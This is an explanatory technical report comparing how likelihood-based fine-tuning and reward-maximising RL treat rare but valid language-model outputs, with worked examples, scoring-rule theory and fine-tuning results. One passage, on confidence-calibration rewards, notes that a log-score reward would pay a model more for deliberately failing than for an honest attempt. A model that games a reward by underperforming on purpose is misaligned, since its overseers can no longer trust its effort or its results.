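# Why likelihood training punishes near-zero probability on data and reward maximisation does not

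## What do the two kinds of training measure?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually build one in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training then adapts it to particular uses, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems. Two post-training methods are central to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect a fixed set of prompts with responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

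SFT and RL both make good responses more probable, but they differ in how they treat a good response that the model almost never gives. SFT's penalty for giving such a response too little probability has no upper limit, whereas RL's penalty is tiny and often zero. This difference comes from the formulas that the two methods optimise.

### From tokens to the probability of a response

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere around ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers:

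p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. The last token marks the end of the response. If the model always eventually produces that token, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability that one response gains must come from others.

Products shrink quickly. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, even though the model was confident at every step. A single token at 0.001 holds the whole response to 0.001 or less, however predictable the rest of it is. In practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

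The network does not output probabilities directly. For each token v it outputs a score z(v), called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As Aboulalaâ explains, softmax is useful because the network can output any numbers and softmax will make them positive and sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.

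Because finite logits never give a probability of exactly zero, training can make a response arbitrarily unlikely but cannot rule it out, except through rounding on real hardware.

RL researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy over complete responses rather than individual tokens. This definition is convenient for comparing the two kinds of training and allows a very small example.

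### A prompt with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. A is common, but B is rare. B might be a geometric proof of something that nearly everyone proves by algebra.

| Response | Status | Frequency in the data, d | Model's probability, p | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, common | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | correct, rare | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 |
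| C | wrong | 0 | 0.399 | 0 |

The data column gives the share of training responses to this prompt that are A, B or C. The model column gives the model's probabilities for the same responses at one point during training. B's probability in the model is one-fiftieth of its share in the data, and its logit is about 6.4 below A's.

The example simplifies by giving each response its own logit, so training on one response changes the probabilities of the others only through the division in softmax. Real networks share their parameters across all responses, so a step that raises A may also raise or lower B for reasons unrelated to the objective. Huang and colleagues make the same simplification in one of their theorems to separate the effect of the objective from that of parameter sharing.

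### One training step of each kind

An SFT step begins with a small random batch of prompt-response pairs from the dataset. The network computes the probability of each recorded response token, given the prompt and the recorded tokens before it. The loss for each response is its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The optimiser then moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The model generates no text during this step. In the example, about 95 in every 100 draws from the dataset are A and 5 are B, and B keeps appearing at that rate however improbable it becomes under the model.

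An RL step begins with prompts alone. The model samples responses to them and a scoring rule grades each one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is an automatic checker that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Such a checker has no derivative, so the optimiser cannot trace the reward back through it. REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, gets round the problem with an identity from calculus, ∇p(y) = p(y) · ∇log p(y), where ∇ stands for the gradient. The identity turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over the model's own samples. Per response, the two steps then look much alike:

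SFT: move along ∇log p(y), with y from the data

REINFORCE: move along r(y) · ∇log p(y), with y from the model

Of every 1,000 samples in the example, about 600 are A, 399 are C and one is B.

Most practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each score. Lambert shows that this makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. GRPO, a widely used variant, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) sets the score to zero when every response in the group earns the same reward, so the model learns as little about the task from a group of all-correct responses as from a group of all-wrong ones.

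"On-policy" training uses samples from the current model. Lambert notes that in the strict sense the samples come from the model exactly as it stands, while a looser sense also allows samples from an earlier checkpoint. The strict sense matters here, although many implementations take a few gradient steps on each batch before sampling again.

### The two objectives side by side

Averaged over many steps, the two procedures pursue these goals for a single prompt:

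SFT: minimise Σ d(y) · (−log p(y))

RL: maximise Σ p(y) · r(y)

Both sums run over all responses. Averaging over prompts as well gives the full objectives.

The SFT formula weights the logarithm of the model's probability for each response by how often that response appears in the data. The result, called the cross-entropy loss, measures how well the model's distribution fits the data, response by response. The RL formula weights each response's reward by the model's probability of producing that response, without a logarithm. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sum is the total probability that the model puts on correct responses, regardless of how that total is divided among them.

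*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two objectives, except that its RL objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Lambert reports that such penalties have become less common with the shift to RLVR and that many reasoning projects switch them off entirely. The objective without the penalty is the better place to start, because the penalty introduces its own logarithm.

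### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the literature discusses these objectives through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over the first distribution only. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, holds p fixed as the target, adjusts q, and calls KL(p || q) the forward KL and KL(q || p) the reverse KL. Following that usage, forward KL in this report is KL(target || model), an average over what the target produces, and reverse KL is KL(model || target), an average over what the model produces.

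The direction of the KL divergence determines which mistakes are penalised heavily. Suppose a target puts 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, and a model has dropped B and puts everything on A. The forward KL is infinite, because B contributes 0.05 · log(0.05 / 0). The reverse KL is log(1 / 0.95), or about 0.05. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on reward training for diffusion models, describes this second case as collapse "without penalty", which is a slight overstatement. The dropped response contributes exactly zero, but its probability moves to A, and the surplus there adds a small penalty. Reverse KL is infinite only for the opposite mistake, when the model produces something the target rules out. Measured against the data in the table, the example model has an infinite reverse KL because of C.

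This is why researchers often call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a region where a distribution concentrates its probability. Amos adds a condition that people often omit, which is that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model is not flexible enough to match its target. If the model can match the target exactly, both directions reach their minimum at the same place.

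SFT minimises forward KL, because its cross-entropy loss equals KL(data || model) plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. Plain reward maximisation does not minimise a KL divergence in either direction. The objective becomes a reverse KL, towards a particular target, only when it includes the penalty that Chen and colleagues use. Writers who describe RL as "reverse KL" usually assume that penalty.

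The labels "forward" and "reverse" KL can be misleading, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the penalty term in GRPO, conclude that near a stable point it acts like KL(reference || policy), and call this the "reverse" KL. The name is reasonable, since the usual RL penalty is KL(policy || reference). But in the usage adopted here, KL(reference || policy) is a forward KL when the reference model is the target.

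### Coverage, pass rate and pass@k

Coverage, broadly, is how much probability a model keeps on valid responses, including rare ones. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

Huang and colleagues define response coverage as the average over prompts of 1 / (total probability of the best-scoring responses), which is the expected number of samples needed to get a best-scoring response. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a coverage profile, the chance that a response drawn from the data is at least N times less probable under the model than under the data. Smaller is better for both measures. In the example, response coverage is 1 / 0.601, or about 1.66, and it would hardly change if B vanished. The coverage profile at N = 10 is 0.05, exactly B's share of the data. A model can therefore have excellent response coverage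 while its coverage profile shows that it is losing B.

The pass rate is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces pass@k to the paper that introduced Codex, a model for writing code. For independent samples and a pass rate of p, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even a pass rate of 0.01 gives a pass@256 of about 0.92, so pass@k at large k shows whether a model can still reach a correct answer that it rarely gives. Estimating pass@k properly takes at least k samples per prompt. The standard estimate uses n ≥ k samples and is the share of their subsets of size k that contain at least one correct sample.

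With 0/1 rewards, the expected reward is the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL maximises the average pass rate, while maximum likelihood maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate. The likelihood here is the probability of giving any correct response, so it combines the probabilities of A and B before taking the logarithm, whereas SFT on recorded responses takes a separate logarithm for each.

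Pass@k also pools all correct responses. The example model has a pass rate of 0.601 and a pass@5 of about 0.99, and both would stay almost the same if the model stopped producing B. Pass@k is a good measure of lost coverage only on prompts where every correct response is rare, because a common correct response keeps the score high even when a rare one is lost.

Response B makes up 5% of the examples, and the checker would accept it, but the model gives it only one time in a thousand. The SFT loss has a separate term for B, −0.05 · log p(B). B adds only p(B) to the expected reward, currently 0.001 out of a total of 0.601.

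## Why does negative log-likelihood grow without limit near zero probability?

The loss for one recorded response is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to it. A response with probability 1 costs nothing. As p falls towards zero, the loss climbs more and more steeply:

| Probability, p | Loss, −ln p | Slope, −1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −100 |
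| 0.001 | 6.91 | −1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 11.51 | −100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | −1,000,000 |

The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. From 0.1 downwards, each row adds the same 2.30 nats, because dividing p by ten always adds ln 10. A positive probability can be divided by ten any number of times without reaching zero, so the loss has no upper limit. But it grows slowly compared with how fast the probability shrinks. A response with probability one in a million has only about twenty times the loss of a response with probability one half. The loss is infinite only when the probability is exactly zero, which finite logits never produce.

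### Why a logarithm?

Suppose a model receives two unrelated prompts. The probability it assigns to both recorded responses is the product of their separate probabilities, and a sensible loss for the pair is the sum of their separate losses. The only continuous functions that turn products into sums in this way are multiples of the logarithm.

The loss can't have a maximum if losses on independent events must add. A coin flip predicted at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, so twenty flips have a loss of 13.9 nats, and the probability of that exact sequence is about one in a million. If the loss had a maximum, flips beyond some number would have to add nothing to it.

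The loss is also the length of the message a sender would need to transmit a response in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has the same model. A codeword of n bits uses up a share 2⁻ⁿ of all available binary strings, so short codewords are scarce and should go to common responses. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) gives the ideal length for a response of probability p as −log₂ p bits, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that arithmetic coding, a standard method, needs at most two bits more.

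In the three-response example, the ideal codeword length is 0.74 bits for A and about 10 bits for B. If B's probability were one in a million, it would need 20 bits, and if it were zero, B would have no finite codeword. Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse for compressors that keep their inputs in alphabetical order. Any efficient compressor of this kind can be used to build a language model that gives each possible output a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus its codeword length, which is above zero whenever the codeword is finite.

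The logarithm also arises in statistics as a scoring rule, which grades a stated probability distribution against the outcome that then occurs. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, call a rule proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other distribution does equally well. The log score, −log p, where p is the probability stated for the outcome that occurred, is strictly proper. Stating a wrong distribution raises the expected log score above its minimum by KL(truth || statement).

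The log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the only proper scores with this property are the log score and its rescaled or shifted versions. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this result to a 1979 paper by Bernardo.

The logarithm follows from requiring that the expected loss be lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Let the loss be a function f(p) of the probability p assigned to the observed outcome, and let d be each outcome's true frequency. At p = d, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, so d · f′(d) must be equal for all outcomes. With three or more outcomes, two of the frequencies can take any positive values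 that sum to less than one, so d · f′(d) must be the same constant for every d between 0 and 1. The slope of f is therefore proportional to 1/d, which makes f a logarithm.

For text, a scoring rule has to be local in practice. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, which makes a score that depends on all of their probabilities impractical to compute.

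### A proper score with a ceiling

Properness alone does not force an infinite penalty. The Brier score, which is also strictly proper, adds up the squared errors over all outcomes:

Brier loss = (1 − p(observed))² + Σ p(y)², summing over the outcomes that did not occur

The Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, ranges from 0 to 2. A forecaster therefore loses at most 2 when an event happens, whether they gave it a probability of 0.001, 0.000001 or zero.

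Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating the wrong distribution is the squared distance between the model and data distributions. In the example, this distance is 0.2841. If the model moves B's 0.001 to A, the distance falls to 0.2835, because the model had given A too little probability too. Dropping B therefore improves the Brier score slightly but makes NLL infinite. If a model matched the data exactly, moving all of B's 0.05 to A would raise the penalty from 0 to 0.005.

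Shao and colleagues give a starker example with 100 labels, where the target probability is 0.901 for one label and 0.001 for each of the other 99. Higher scores are better. A model that puts all its probability on the 0.901 label scores minus infinity under the logarithmic score, but 0.8020 under the Brier score, where the best possible score is 0.8119.

Capping the logarithmic score keeps the loss finite, but the score is then no longer proper, as *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper trains a language model to forecast events and rewards it with a scoring rule. Its logarithmic version treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss to 6.91. For an event with a true probability of 0.0005, forecasts of zero and 0.0005 both lose 6.91 if the event happens, but the forecast of zero does slightly better if it doesn't. The capped score therefore favours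 a forecast of zero for events with a true probability below 0.001. The paper's main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no cap.

Sometimes a bounded score is the better choice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to train a model to give an answer and its confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.5, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. With a log score in place of the squared error, the average would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of zero, gets 0 under either reward, so the log version gives a higher reward for failing on purpose than for an honest attempt at a hard question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the average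 gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the squared-error reward and 0.37 with RL on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with the squared-error reward and 63.0% with correctness alone.

### Weighting by frequency in the data

Because SFT weights each response's loss by its frequency in the data, the average loss in the example is

0.95 · (−ln 0.60) + 0.05 · (−ln 0.001) = 0.485 + 0.345 ≈ 0.83 nats

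B makes up 5% of the data and about 42% of the loss. If B's probability falls to 0.0001 and A's rises by the same amount, the loss rises by about 0.11, to 0.94, because B's term grows by 0.115 and A's shrinks by about 0.001. Each further tenfold fall in B's probability adds another 0.115 to B's term, which is 2.30 times B's frequency in the data. For a response that occurred once in a million examples, each tenfold fall would add only 0.0000023, and a response absent from the dataset has no term in the loss.

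To find the best distribution, consider how much the loss falls per unit of probability that a response gains. That rate is d(y) / p(y), the response's frequency in the data divided by its probability in the model. It is 1.6 for A, 50 for B and 0 for C. As long as the rates differ, moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate reduces the loss. The improvement stops when every response in the data has the same rate and the others have no probability left. Since both d and p sum to one, the common rate must then be 1, which gives

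p(y) = d(y) for every response

The loss is convex in the probabilities, so this stationary point is its minimum. The loss there equals the entropy of the data, 0.20 nats in the example. The model's loss is 0.83 nats, and the 0.63 nats above the minimum are KL(data || model).

### A steep curve but a bounded push

Training adjusts logits, which softmax converts into probabilities, so a large rate for B does not necessarily mean an equally large correction. The rate is 50 here and would be 50,000 if B's probability were one in a million.

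The logarithm of a softmax probability is log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u)). A small rise in the logit z(k) therefore raises log p(k) at the rate 1 − p(k) and lowers the log-probability of every other response at the rate p(k). Response k accounts for a share d(k) of the data, so the average push on its logit is

d(k) · (1 − p(k)) − (1 − d(k)) · p(k) = d(k) − p(k)

This is the direction of gradient descent, the negative of the gradient. In the example it is +0.350 for A, +0.049 for B and −0.399 for C. If B had a probability of one in a million, its push would be 0.0500 to four decimal places, and it can never exceed 0.05.

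The gradient with respect to B's logit stays bounded because two factors cancel. For a single occurrence of B, the loss has a slope of −1/p in B's probability, p. The derivative of p with respect to B's logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as fast as the slope grows when p approaches zero. Their product is −(1 − p). *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result token by token. It writes the size of the gradient as an error, 1 − p, multiplied by a gate that depends on the loss function, and for NLL the gate equals 1 at every probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gradient weights to compare NLL with other losses, including one that replaces log p with p, which multiplies the gradient by p.

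Once B is rare, lowering its logit by one adds almost exactly one nat to the loss per occurrence of B, however low the logit already is. The loss therefore grows without limit, as the table shows, but its slope with respect to the logit never exceeds one in magnitude. This bound doesn't carry over to the network's weights, because the size of a weight update also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the weights.

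A steady push on B's logit may not raise B's probability at once, because A's logit gets a push about seven times as large and softmax divides everything by the total. With full-gradient steps of size 1 on the three logits, B's probability falls from 0.0010 to about 0.00086 over the first four steps, while probability moves from C to A. The common response, A, makes the large early gains. B, the rare one, starts to recover after those four steps and catches up as the push on A's logit fades.

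Under the Brier score, the push on B's logit shrinks in proportion to p(B). When B occurs, differentiating the Brier loss through softmax gives a push of 2p(B) times the loss. At p(B) = 0.001 that is 0.003, compared with 0.999 for NLL. Brier training therefore does very little to raise the probability of a response that the model has almost stopped producing, even though the score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected loss is lowest at the true probabilities.

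This may partly explain what Shao and colleagues saw when they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. They made the Brier score computable by applying it to each token, which requires a sum over only the vocabulary. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and ended with the best results, while those trained with the Brier score were slowest and worst. They suggest that one cause was the log score's larger early gradients, and another was the use of settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log score.

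The order of the two scores changed in fine-tuning. Tuning LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model, on instructions with the Brier score gave better English-to-German translations than tuning it with the log score (29.2 against 25.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations). In a separate test, fine-tuning a smaller translation model with the Brier score improved its translations but clearly worsened its log score. A strong push to raise the probability of unlikely tokens evidently matters most when the model has learned little.

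### What costs little

NLL punishes a model severely for leaving out something that the data contain, but mildly for adding things that they do not. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) make the point with a deliberately bad model in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Take a good model and mix it with a source of garbage, so that 99% of all samples are garbage. The mixture still gives each real response at least one-hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it:

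−log(0.01 · p_good + 0.99 · p_garbage) ≤ −log p_good + log 100

The loss per response rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever its length. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token. Theis and colleagues were writing about images, where two models' losses on small pictures can differ by thousands of nats, so an extra 4.6 would be hard to notice.

For a model that predicts one token at a time, nearly all of this extra loss falls at the start of the response. Suppose the good model gives the first recorded token a probability of 0.1, while the garbage source picks evenly among 50,000 tokens. The recorded token is then 5,000 times as likely under the good model, which changes the odds from 99 to 1 for garbage to about 50 to 1 against it, so from the second token on, the mixture predicts almost as well as the good model alone. When the mixture generates a response itself, it has no recorded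 text to make garbage less likely, and 99 of every 100 responses are worthless.

The example model shows the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. Of its 0.63 nats of excess loss, 0.51 come from giving probability 0.399 to the wrong answer, and 0.12 from dividing the remainder badly between A and B. Raising the share of wrong answers to 99%, without changing that division, would increase the first figure to 4.6. The loss from neglecting B can grow without limit, but it grows slowly because B has a weight of only 0.05. B's probability would have to fall about forty orders of magnitude below its share in the data to add as much loss as 99% wrong answers. So although the loss grows without limit near zero probability, at ordinary probabilities a moderate amount of wrong output can easily add more loss than the near-disappearance of a rare response.

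Aboulalaâ describes the support of models trained with NLL (the set of outputs with non-zero probability) as broad and permissive, because a model that must cover every training text also puts probability on texts that nobody wrote. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) attributes this to the loss on unseen text. If a word appeared after the model had given it almost no probability, the loss would be very large. A low loss therefore requires some probability on unlikely words in any context, unless the model can tell exactly which words are impossible.

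Theis and colleagues show how this affects a model too simple to match its target by fitting a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimising forward KL gave a wide curve that avoided extremely small probabilities at the data points but put much of its mass where there were no data. Minimising either of two other distance measures gave a curve that fitted one cluster well but did not cover the rest.

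### Training from data samples alone

Forward KL compares the model with the process that produced the data, whose probabilities are unknown. A developer can still minimise it, because those probabilities appear only in the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The rest is the cross-entropy loss, which the developer estimates by running the model on recorded responses and averaging −log p. Reverse KL also requires averaging log d(y), the log-probability of a response under the data process, over responses that the model writes. A collection of text does not supply d(y), because a response missing from it might be impossible or just uncollected.

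The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) proves that forward KL is the only f-divergence whose gradient can be computed from data samples without knowing their true probability d(y). An f-divergence measures the gap between two distributions using the ratio t = d(y) / p(y) and a convex function f. When the post writes the gradient as an average over the data, each sample's ∇log p has the weight f(t)/t − f′(t). For forward KL, f(t) = t log t, so the weight is always −1. For any other f-divergence, the weight varies with t, so computing it requires the unknown d(y). Theis and colleagues note that one such divergence, the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, generally cannot be optimised directly from samples. Generative adversarial networks approximate it using a second network.

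The proof covers only f-divergences. The squared distance behind the Brier score is not an f-divergence, and Dawid and colleagues show that samples are enough to minimise the distance associated with any proper score. But computing the Brier score still requires the model's probability for every possible outcome, which is feasible for a vocabulary of tokens but not for all possible responses. NLL requires only the probability of the response in the dataset, which the model computes in a single pass.

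## How far does likelihood training protect rare outputs in practice?

The unlimited penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. In the three-response example, B made up 5% of the data for its prompt, but many fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt. If that response is A, B's frequency d is 0, and the average push on its logit, d − p, is −0.001 instead of +0.049. Training then lowers the logits of both B, a correct response, and C, a wrong one, because neither is in the data.

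When a prompt has one recorded response, the loss on that response determines how much probability is left for all the others. At a loss of ε nats, the recorded response has probability e^(−ε), so the others share 1 − e^(−ε), which is less than ε. A loss of 0.01 nats therefore leaves less than 1% for all other responses combined, including valid ones, and a loss of zero leaves none.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) was an early description of this problem. If the data contain "I like coffee", training lowers the probability of "tea" and every other alternative until "coffee" has all of it. The simplest version of the paper's remedy stops training on a token once it is the model's top choice.

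B may still survive, because a network does not learn each prompt separately. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar problems with one proof each, and 50 of the proofs are geometric. If the network cannot tell which problems have geometric proofs, its average loss is lowest, at 0.20 nats, when it gives geometric proofs a probability of about 5% on every problem. If it memorises each problem's proof, it can remove that loss, but it then produces only one kind of proof for each problem. Memorisation is easier with a small dataset and many passes over it. Li, Chen and colleagues likewise consider the issue less serious in pretraining, where the data are vast.

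### From KL to best-of-N

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues study how well a model covers the responses a data process produces, including those absent from the dataset, and relate the coverage profile to forward KL. Both measures use the log ratio of a response's probability under the data process to its probability under the model. Forward KL is the average log ratio over responses drawn from the data process, and the coverage profile is the share of those responses whose log ratio is at least log N. A few very large log ratios can therefore dominate the KL while barely affecting the profile.

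A low KL does guarantee a good profile, though only weakly:

coverage profile at N ≤ KL(data || model) / log(N/e), for N > e

This is because the KL equals the sum of p(y) · (t log t − t + 1) over all responses, where t is the ratio d(y)/p(y). None of these terms is negative. A response with t ≥ N contributes at least d(y) · (log N − 1), so the KL is at least the coverage profile times log(N/e).

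In the example, the KL is 0.63, so the bound at N = 10 is 0.49, while the actual profile is 0.05. The bound becomes useless for long responses. A KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and N would then have to be about 10⁴⁴ for the bound to fall to 0.1.

The profile matters because of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the profile at some level M is no more than one half. Then 2M · log(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the average score within the profile plus ε of what a single draw from the target distribution would earn. (Scores here run from 0 to 1.)

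A good profile is also necessary, in the sense that for any N there is a scoring rule under which best-of-N falls short of one draw from the target by at least half the profile at 2N. The rule gives 1 only to the responses that the model under-weights by a factor of 2N or more. N samples from the model find such a response at most half as often as one draw from the target does. In the example, if the scorer accepts only B, one draw from the data distribution succeeds with probability 0.05, while ten draws from the model succeed with probability 0.01. The shortfall is 0.04, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.025.

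### When a rare event is missing from the sample

Suppose an event has a true frequency of q, and a dataset holds n independent observations. With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, about 37% of datasets contain no occurrence at all. The NLL minimum, which copies the frequencies in the dataset, then gives the event a probability of zero, and the forward KL from the true distribution is infinite. Since this can happen at any n, the expected KL is infinite however large the dataset. (A network with finite logits would have a very large KL instead.)

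*The Coverage Principle* splits the problem in two to show that the coverage profile behaves much better. Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure.

- If n is large compared with log(1/δ)/q, the event's observed frequency is at least q/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. The model then under-weights the event by a factor of two at most, and the profile is zero for any N above 2.
- If n is smaller than that, the model may miss the event completely. But q is then at most about log(1/δ)/n, and the profile cannot exceed q.

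Either way, the profile is at most log(1/δ)/n, up to a constant factor, and it stays this low only because the event is rare. This protects the average response but not the event itself, which has still vanished in 37% of the datasets.

Individually rare responses can together have substantial probability. Suppose 1,000 different responses each have a true frequency of 0.0001, so together they make up 10% of the data distribution. A dataset of 1,000 observations has a 0.90 probability of missing any given one of them. A model that copied the observed frequencies would therefore give zero probability to about 9% of future responses.

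The paper's main theorem extends the two-outcome case to general models. Let M(α) be the number of models needed to represent a whole class, so that every model in the class is within α of a representative in its log-probability for every response. For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest training loss satisfies

coverage profile at N ≲ (1/log N) · [log M(ε)/n + ε] + [log M(c · log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

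Here ≲ means "up to a constant factor", c is a fixed constant, and ε takes whatever value makes the bound smallest. The first part counts models at a fine resolution and shrinks as N grows. The second part allows for responses missing from the sample and counts models only at a coarse resolution. Response length does not appear explicitly in either part, and the paper proves that neither part can be dropped in general.

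The proof relies on the logarithm. If a model gives a large share of responses only 1/N of their true probability, the dataset will probably contain many of them, and each raises the model's loss by about log N compared with the true distribution. The model can have a lower loss than the true distribution on other training examples by luck, but only by a limited amount. So a model that under-weights a large enough share of responses in this way has a higher training loss than the true distribution and cannot be the best fit.

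The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data process exactly, and it needs a class that is small relative to the dataset. If a network can memorise every prompt in a small fine-tuning set, as when each prompt has one response and the training loss is near zero, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Coverage also depends on the optimiser. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can give coverage that worsens with response length, and that rescaling the gradients by their size removes this dependence.

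### Graph puzzles

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas with small transformers that had to find a path through a layered graph. In one experiment, each puzzle had four valid paths, but the data contained only one. One rule picked that path in 90% of puzzles, and the opposite rule picked it in the rest. The graph determined which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to learn. KL fell throughout training, while the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse. Memorisation does not explain the decline, because every batch contained fresh puzzles.

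An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. A model that divides its probability equally between the two rules has a KL of 0.69 nats and never under-weights the recorded path by more than a factor of two. Moving to a 90/10 split lowers the KL to 0.33, but the model now under-weights the recorded path tenfold in the rarer kind of puzzle, so the profile at N = 5 rises from 0 to 0.10. The chance of producing the recorded path rises from 0.50 to 0.82 with one sample but falls from 0.97 to 0.94 with five. NLL stops the rarer rule from disappearing but keeps it at 10%, which is too little for best-of-5.

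A second experiment used 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of puzzles there was only one valid path. In another 5%, half of the layers offered a choice that depended on a rule too hard to learn. The final KL grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile did not. A model that guesses evenly loses 0.69 nats per choice, so the hard puzzles add about 0.14 nats to the average KL with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. But they add 0.05 to the coverage profile at N = 10, whatever the number of layers.

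### Long fine-tuning and overconfidence

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that SFT can reduce coverage in a real language model, in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using only the final answers, and tested it on 500 others.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
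|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model got better at answering correctly in one attempt but much worse at finding the correct answer in many attempts. The same happened with a larger model, Llama-3-70B.

They attribute this to overconfidence. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other has a success rate of 50% with any number of samples. A model that gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of 0.1 has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@50 is above 99%. As fine-tuning went on, the Llama model put more and more probability on its favourite answer to each test problem, and most of its very confident answers were wrong. Easy examples contributed most to the damage, and by late in the first epoch, further training on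 the easiest problems was already making pass@256 worse.

An altered loss gives more direct evidence for this explanation. It replaces −log p with −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), where N is the planned number of samples, so the gradient for an example nearly vanishes once its p is well above 1/N. Training with this loss kept the model less confident and improved pass@N at large N, but somewhat lowered pass@1.

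Here the model lost the small probability it had given to correct answers to problems outside the training set, rather than a second valid answer to a training prompt. The training loss has no term for answers to problems outside the training set.

The decline was much milder when the data contained worked solutions. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop within the margin of error. An approximate version of the altered loss reached a pass@64 of 64.3% after five epochs, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for NLL.

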